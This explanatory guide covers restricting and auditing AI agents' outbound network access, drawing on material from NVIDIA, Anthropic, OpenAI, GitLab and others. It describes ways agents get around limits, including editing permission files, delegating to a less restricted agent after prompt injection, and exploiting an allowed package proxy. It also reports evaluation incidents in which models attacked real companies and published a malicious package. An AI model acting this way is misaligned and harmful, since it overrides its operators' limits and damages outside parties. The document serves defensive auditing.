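Other files can change an agent's limits. NVIDIA warns that some coding tools keep permission settings in the project folder, and that startup scripts for add-ons may run outside the sandbox. An agent that can edit those files may be able to get around a network rule it can't edit directly. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from making such edits, even with a user's approval, so that a person has to make them by hand.

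### Delegation to a less restricted agent

An agent may also get around its limits by asking another agent for help. Suppose the support agent can't open websites but can send questions to the research agent. An injected instruction tells the support agent to have a web address checked, and the address contains a customer's phone number. When the research agent opens the page, it sends the phone number to the website, although each agent has stayed within its own tier.

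The strict solution is to give a delegated task only the permissions that both agents have. Since the support agent has no web access, the task would have none either, and the research agent would be useless to it. A looser rule might let the support agent send only a product name from a fixed list and have the research agent reply with the matching manual page. That leaves little room for private data in the request.

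The reply is also a risk because it can bring a stranger's text into the support agent's context. Meta's rule applies to one session at a time. Here the research session has A and C, and the support session might have only B and C, but together they have all three. When agents exchange free text, the operator should count their properties as if they were a single agent.

OpenAI proposes giving each task a token that identifies the agent and the person who started the work. The agent would exchange this token for narrower, short-lived credentials for particular services. A helper agent could then act only with authority that came from the original task. OpenAI adds that stopping a task may not cancel credentials already issued to another service, so staff have to revoke those separately.

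### Approval by a person

NVIDIA's red team wants a person to approve every action that falls outside the rules, and rejects products that ask once and then allow the same action again. Approving a download from a file-sharing site, for example, shouldn't also permit a later upload to it. But the team warns in the same guidance that frequent requests make careless approval more likely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of how serious this problem is. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that figure alone proves little because most prompts probably concern safe commands. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment without knowing what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.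 Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habit explains only part of the failure, since testers missed about five in six even early on. They might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects, and a prompt to pay a named shop £400 may be easier to judge than a technical command. Still, the result suggests that a person's approval is a weak main safeguard for any role with all three properties.

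Limiting an agent to a sandbox reduces the number of decisions its user has to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The sandbox limits file and network access, and commands within those limits run without a prompt. When a command tries to reach a new domain, a proxy prompts the user for approval. Anthropic doesn't report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

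NVIDIA's layered approach has a similar effect. Company denylists block some actions, most work within the project folder needs no approval, and permanent rules cover specific exceptions, so a person decides only the remaining requests. If the same request keeps coming back, the operator should review it and change the rule, because saving a hurried approval would give the agent access without that review.

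OpenAI recommends that approval prompts show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. "Send 212 customer addresses to an outside server" gives a reviewer more information than "use the export tool". OpenAI also prefers temporary approvals over permanent increases in access.

Anthropic's alternative is a classifier that reviews actions in place of the user, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. Willison points out that 11% still got through. He accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking the user for approval, but wants more independent confirmation that it stops prompt injection. He also doubts that it could recognize a malicious package presented as a normal part of running tests. NVIDIA's red team is more sceptical of using models as judges, and reports that social engineering and gradual persuasion routinely defeat such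 models.

An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier on. Without it, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test gives little information about what the classifier adds. A classifier seems a reasonable replacement for routine prompts, but not for the tier or for a person's decision about a large payment.

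### What the limits cost in useful work

Interruptions measurably slow work. Anthropic says that, among the Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the classifier, those using it submit about 25% more pull requests. *Running auto mode in production* adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. More productive developers may also have been quicker to switch, and more pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software.

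These numbers measure the benefit of fewer prompts but don't show how many tasks fail because a tier is too narrow. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, gives a rough idea of the trade-off. OpenAI's security chief, whom Willison quotes, says the mode removes some functionality and is intended for people at higher risk. OpenAI evidently thinks most users would rather keep that functionality.

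The security benefit is easier to see for a role with access to valuable data. When NVIDIA's red team attacked agents that had strict network limits, it had to work through the agent, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. The limits reduced the damage, but the team could still extract some login keys through the chat window.

OpenAI warns that controls that block legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. It recommends starting with a clearly defined purpose and widening access as evidence builds that the limits work. When a rule blocks a task, the message should identify the rule and explain what would justify an exception.

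## Auditing the limits: logs, tests and configuration checks

An operator who widens an agent's access step by step needs evidence at each step that the existing limits work. To provide it, an audit has to answer three questions:

1. Is the policy right for the agent's role?
2. Do the settings match the policy?
3. Do the limits hold while the agent runs?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) compares incidents at four AI developers whose models went beyond what their cybersecurity tests allowed. Moonshot AI's allowlist was too permissive, so enforcing it perfectly would not have helped. Anthropic and Meta meant their models to be offline, but misconfigured environments gave the models internet access. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown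 software flaw, which a review of the settings would not have revealed.

Someone who knows the work has to judge the policy by asking what each permitted host makes possible. An agent can use an allowed service's own connections to reach other hosts, and GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) warns that an agent may gain those connections by taking over the service. OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in a package proxy that was on their allowlist and could reach the whole internet. GitLab therefore recommends limiting such a proxy to the registries it serves and blocking routes that package downloads never use, such as the proxy's administration pages. An auditor should treat any internal service that an agent can reach as if it faced the internet.

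### What a configuration check can establish

Software can compare settings with a policy quickly and often. LatticeFlow, which sells tools for testing AI systems, publishes one such check for agents on Anthropic's platform. According to its *Egress Control (Claude Managed Agent)*, the check uses an environment's identifier to retrieve its network settings from Anthropic. It scores the environment 1 if the settings restrict outbound traffic to an allowlist and 0 if they leave it unrestricted.

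LatticeFlow states that the check "does not verify runtime enforcement", so an environment would score 1 even if a fault in the proxy let every request through. The check also can't examine environments that customers host themselves, and it reports an error for those.

The score reveals little about the policy either, since an allowlist with one internal server scores 1 and so does one that includes a public file-sharing site. A more thorough check would compare every entry, method restriction and rate cap with the approved version. Still, a company with hundreds of environments could run LatticeFlow's check every hour to find one that somebody had switched to unrestricted access. If the person switched it back before the next check, only a record of changes to the settings would show that it had happened.

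Reading a settings file can also mislead an auditor who doesn't know which other settings affect it. The domain list in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, for example, doesn't limit the agent's requests if the firewall is off. In strict mode, GitLab's agent platform ignores any hosts that a project adds to its own allowlist, so the agent can reach fewer hosts than the file lists.

### What a useful log record contains

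To find out what an agent did, an auditor needs a record of each request, including the ones the proxy allowed. A record with the following fields would support most investigations.

| Field | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time, agent identity and role | Which agent sent the request, and which limits should have applied |
| User and task | Whether the request had anything to do with the work |
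| Host name, numerical address and port | Where the data went, even if the host name was false |
| Method and path | Whether the agent was reading or writing, and which resource it used |
| Bytes sent and received | Whether a large file could have left |
| Decision and the rule behind it | Whether the right control acted, and for the right reason |
| Policy version | Which rules were in force at that moment |

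The policy version matters because some products let developers change the rules for a running sandbox. In an example from Cloudflare, a program allows two hosts while it installs packages and then blocks all web requests. A request to one of those hosts that was proper during installation could therefore be a serious fault five minutes later. Without the version, an auditor would have to reconstruct the rules from other records.

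The proxy should fill in these fields itself. If it copies the agent's name from a header that the agent writes, a hijacked agent can put another agent's name on its requests. The log also has to be stored where the agent can't change it. A proxy outside the sandbox can send each record to separate storage, using an account that can add entries but not edit or delete them. The agent should have no login for that storage, and ideally neither should the people who run it.

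Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* includes a sample read-only rule that logs the method and address of each request it refuses, but not of those it permits. If an agent leaked a password in the address of a permitted GET request, the log would have no record of it. If the operator logs permitted requests too, they have to restrict who may read the log, because full addresses can contain passwords and private searches.

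A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic has to leave the method and path fields empty. It also can't count the requests, because a program can send hundreds of them through one encrypted connection. An auditor who treats each connection as one request may wrongly conclude that an agent stayed within its cap. GitHub's firewall has four log levels, from "debug" to "error", and an auditor should confirm that the chosen level records permitted requests as well as refused ones.

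### A log made from common parts

A Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) post shows how an operator can build such a log from existing open-source software. The author wanted to run OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, on a network without having to trust the assistant. The setup combined NGINX, a web server and proxy, with OpenTelemetry, a standard format and set of tools for recording what software does.

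Every request from the agent has to go through NGINX, because firewall rules drop all other outbound traffic. For each request, NGINX produces a "span", a timed record of one operation. A separate program, the collector, receives the spans and can write them to an audit log or pass them to security software. The same NGINX server also handles the messages users send to the agent, so an auditor can match a user's message with the outside requests that followed it.

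The author ran this on a single machine and used the recorded traffic to write stricter rules. One version blocked everything except nginx.org and the search engine DuckDuckGo. CNCF describes it as a passion project and reports no attacks on it, so it is better evidence that the design is practical than that it is secure. The author acknowledges that the proxy is also one more component to protect and monitor. The agent and the collector ran in the same namespace, a subdivision of the system that manages both. A company would do better to keep the log under separate control, in case an agent gained administrator rights over the namespace.

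### GitLab's test run

A log records only what agents have done, so someone has to test what else they could do. GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, published a test for its own agent platform in late 2026. GitLab calls an agent's job a "flow", and the sandbox around it should limit its network access and where it can write files.

The test is a flow called Sandbox Probe. As GitLab describes it, the agent runs two fixed scripts and posts their output as a comment. One script reports the expected and actual result of each check, and the other prints the raw command output as evidence. The agent doesn't choose the checks or interpret the results, so it can't mistakenly report a failed check as passed.

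Some of the 14 checks compare the expected settings with those in force on the machine that runs the job. Others try to write files in permitted and protected places. GitLab's default image runs programs as the administrator, who could normally write anywhere, so a blocked write must be due to the sandbox. The remaining checks try to reach each of five domains in three ways.

The GitLab author ran the probe on 16 October 2026 in both of the platform's modes. In flexible mode, a project can add hosts to the list its group's owner has set, while in strict mode it can only remove access. All 14 results matched expectations in both modes. They matched again on 17 November, when the author ran a newer version in flexible mode.

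| Domain | Flexible mode | Strict mode | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| gitlab.com | Allowed | Allowed | The platform always permits its own host |
| registry.npmjs.org | Allowed | Allowed | On GitLab's list of recommended hosts |
| pypi.org | Blocked | Blocked | On the project's denylist, which overrides the recommended list |
| example.com | Allowed | Blocked | On the project's allowlist, which strict mode ignores |
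| httpbin.org | Blocked | Blocked | On no list |

Including httpbin.org makes the test more informative, because it checks that the sandbox refuses a host nobody thought to forbid. Users can replace the five domains with their own and write the expected result beside each one. An operator could turn a whole approved policy into a test file like this and rerun it after every change.

The probe can't show whether an agent can reach an internal database, because traffic to the local machine and to private network addresses doesn't go through the proxy. The proxy also returns the same message, `blocked-by-allowlist`, for every refusal, even for `pypi.org`, which the denylist blocked. An auditor therefore has to work out from the settings which rule applied. GitLab adds that its login tokens remain available inside the sandbox because the agent needs them for its work.

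A passing result also applies only to the project where the probe ran. The Sandbox Probe project deliberately uses GitLab's default image and has no setup script. Another project that uses its own image might run without a sandbox.

### When a run continues without its sandbox

GitLab's sandbox starts only if the image includes Anthropic Sandbox Runtime, the software that creates the sandbox, and the job has permission to set up isolated views of users and files. If either is missing, GitLab by default runs the flow anyway and puts a warning in the job log, such as "can't create sandbox (insufficient privileges), running command directly". The network rules then have no effect, and the agent can reach anything the machine running the job can reach.

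This is a form of failing open, and it is easy to overlook because the agent fixes the bug, the tests pass, and nobody has a reason to read the log. A configuration check would also pass, since the settings page still shows the same allowlist. The probe guards against this by printing `ACTIVE` or `NOT ACTIVE` at the top of its report. If it prints `NOT ACTIVE`, the results below probably describe an unprotected run.

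Preventing a run without the sandbox is more useful than detecting one. GitLab 19.6 introduced a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", which makes the job fail if there is no sandbox. The setting applies to every project in a group, and a project's own settings file can't turn it off.

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a gap in the setting, which looks for a command named `srt`. A project with its own image or setup script determines which program has that name, so it could, by mistake or on purpose, supply one that isolates nothing. The setup script also runs before the sandbox starts and can read the login token of whoever triggered the job. GitLab advises requiring a security reviewer's approval for changes to the file that contains the script.

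For jobs that might run unprotected, GitLab recommends restricting outbound traffic on the machine itself, for example with a firewall, which would still apply if the sandbox failed to start. An auditor can test both safeguards by removing the sandbox software from a test image. The job should fail, and if the setting that makes it fail is turned off, the firewall should still block a forbidden host.

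### Six tests to repeat

The same approach works for other products. For the tests below, the auditor needs a server they control, so they can see what arrives, and a test agent with the same role, image and settings as the real one.

| Test | What the auditor does | Result if the limit works |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed host | Request a page from a host on the list | The page arrives, and the log shows an allowed request |
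| Forbidden host | Request a page from the auditor's server, which is on no list | Nothing reaches the server, and the log names the rule that blocked it |
| Private address | Try the cloud metadata address and an internal database, by number and by name | Both attempts fail |
| Forbidden method | Send a harmless POST to an allowed host where the tier permits only reading | The proxy refuses it, although a GET to the same address succeeds |
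| Burst above the cap | Send 30 requests within a second to a bucket that holds 20 and refills at one a second | 20 or 21 succeed and the proxy refuses the rest |
| Dummy secret | Send a fake key in the format of a real one | The filter blocks or redacts it and alerts someone |

The list includes an allowed host because an agent with a broken connection would pass most of the other tests. Every forbidden request would fail, whether or not the rules worked. *Verification testing*, a test playbook for Microsoft's Global Secure Access, makes the check stricter by using a host that an administrator has exempted from a blocked category. The test passes only if the request succeeds and the traffic log contains a matching "Allow" entry. The auditor keeps screenshots of both the result and the log entry.

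Comparing the result with the log also reveals missing entries. If the auditor's server receives a request that isn't in the log, the agent has a route around the proxy. Connectors and separate code-host proxies can provide such routes, so the auditor should repeat the forbidden-host test through every tool the agent has. The auditor should also repeat the burst test with several agents at once, because a test with one agent can't show whether the group's shared cap works.

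One attempt is usually enough to test an exact rule, such as a comparison of host names, but a content filter needs many more. A filter that catches all 30 varied fake keys could still miss almost 10% of similar ones, since a filter with a 9.5% miss rate would have a 5% chance of catching all 30. The auditor should also encode some keys and split others across several requests. The filter will probably miss a few of these, and the operator then knows how much the egress tier has to prevent on its own.

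These tests should run after any change to the image, the policy or the product's version. They should also run on a schedule, because vendors update their presets.

### Evaluations that were online by mistake

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that models had internet access during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. Nobody had tested the isolation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and find a hidden piece of text. Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, provided the environment. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left them connected.

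In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and accessed a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded the company was real.

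Anthropic found these cases, which involved only six runs, by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Sending a request to an outside website before each test would probably have exposed the open connection at once. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The earliest of the six runs dated from April, and the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the activity.

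The review was incomplete because the AI agent used to search for relevant transcripts missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed them. It found no further cases as serious as the four.

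The January run shows how long a fault can go unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 left through the same outbound path that the research model used later. It had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the session going. It then broke into an outside organisation's machine and stopped only when it ran out of tokens. Live monitoring could easily have detected the eight failed attempts to quit. Auditors of similar tests could also check that a model's command to end the session works.

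Meta disclosed a related case on 5 August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access, and that the model exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Irregular said this was the same environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed and involved no sandbox escape. OpenAI has also reported that its models reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test. Three competing developers had therefore relied on Irregular to isolate their tests, and the same type of error affected all three.

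Public accounts of the repair are brief. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, citing a Bloomberg interview from November, reports that Irregular had not configured the tests' isolation controls and fixed this the same day. Irregular had earlier published findings from its own investigation. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that these findings added nothing to previous disclosures and omitted the total number of incidents. Without that number, outsiders can't judge how far the fault spread.

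Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It planned more continuous monitoring, better investigation tools and stricter supplier checks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to a failure of operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models' behaviour made the consequences worse, but the models could not have caused them without an open connection. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

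### What standards ask for

Auditors often need a recognised standard to measure against. Special Publication 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes several that closely fit an agent's web access. The boundary protection control covers monitoring and controlling traffic at a system's edges, and one of its enhancements is to deny traffic by default and allow it by exception. Another control covers enforcing rules about where information may flow. The logging controls call for recording each event's type, time, place, source and outcome, along with the identities involved, and for protecting those records from alteration.

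These controls predate AI agents, and an organisation can meet the logging requirement without recording the task or the policy version. In August 2025, NIST proposed "overlays", selections of its controls adapted to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. GitLab (2026) also mentions a programme on security standards for agents that a NIST centre launched in February 2026. It describes the programme as a reference for identifying agents, authorising them and logging their actions. GitLab was promoting its own product to government agencies at the time.

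OWASP's December 2025 list of risks for agentic applications includes attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of its tools, and abuse of its identity and privileges. An auditor can use the list to check that the tests cover the main attacks. The operator still has to decide how many bytes an agent may send and how many attacks a filter must catch, because the list doesn't include those figures.

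### Measures to track between audits

Between full audits, an operator can track a few numbers to see whether the limits are getting weaker. The most basic is the share of runs in which every control was active. On GitLab's platform, an operator could search the job logs for the sandbox warning. If it appears in one run out of 1,000, a company with 20,000 runs a month has about 20 unprotected runs to investigate each month.

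The share of each role's requests that the proxy blocks is worth tracking. A sudden rise may mean that someone has planted a prompt injection, or only that a package has moved to a new host. A fall to zero also needs an explanation, because the agent may have stopped trying forbidden hosts or the proxy may have stopped blocking them. Operators can tell which by scheduling test requests to a forbidden host and checking whether the proxy blocks them.

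Package proxies should have their own alerts because their normal traffic varies so little. In response to the July incident, GitLab suggests watching for connections that stay open, bulk outbound data, repeated requests for packages that don't exist, and any call to an administration page. In that incident, OpenAI's agents took control of a package proxy within roughly half an hour, so an alert read the next morning would have come too late.

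An operator can count the allowlist entries that no agent has used in the past three months. Each one gives an attacker a possible destination without helping anyone's work, although the owner should confirm that no yearly task needs it. The operator should also count open exceptions and report the age of the oldest as well as the average. Ten exceptions might have an average age of 40 days because nine are new and one has been open for a year.

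The last measure is how long it takes to revoke access, which an operator can find only by running a drill. Someone removes a test host from the list while an agent is downloading a large file from it, then measures how long data continues to flow. The delay may arise because GitLab applies a change to a project's settings file only after someone merges it into the main version of the code, or because a proxy checks new connections against the new list but leaves existing ones open. If revoking access takes 40 minutes, an agent limited to leaking 2.7 MB an hour, as in the earlier example, could still send about 1.8 MB after someone decided to stop it.
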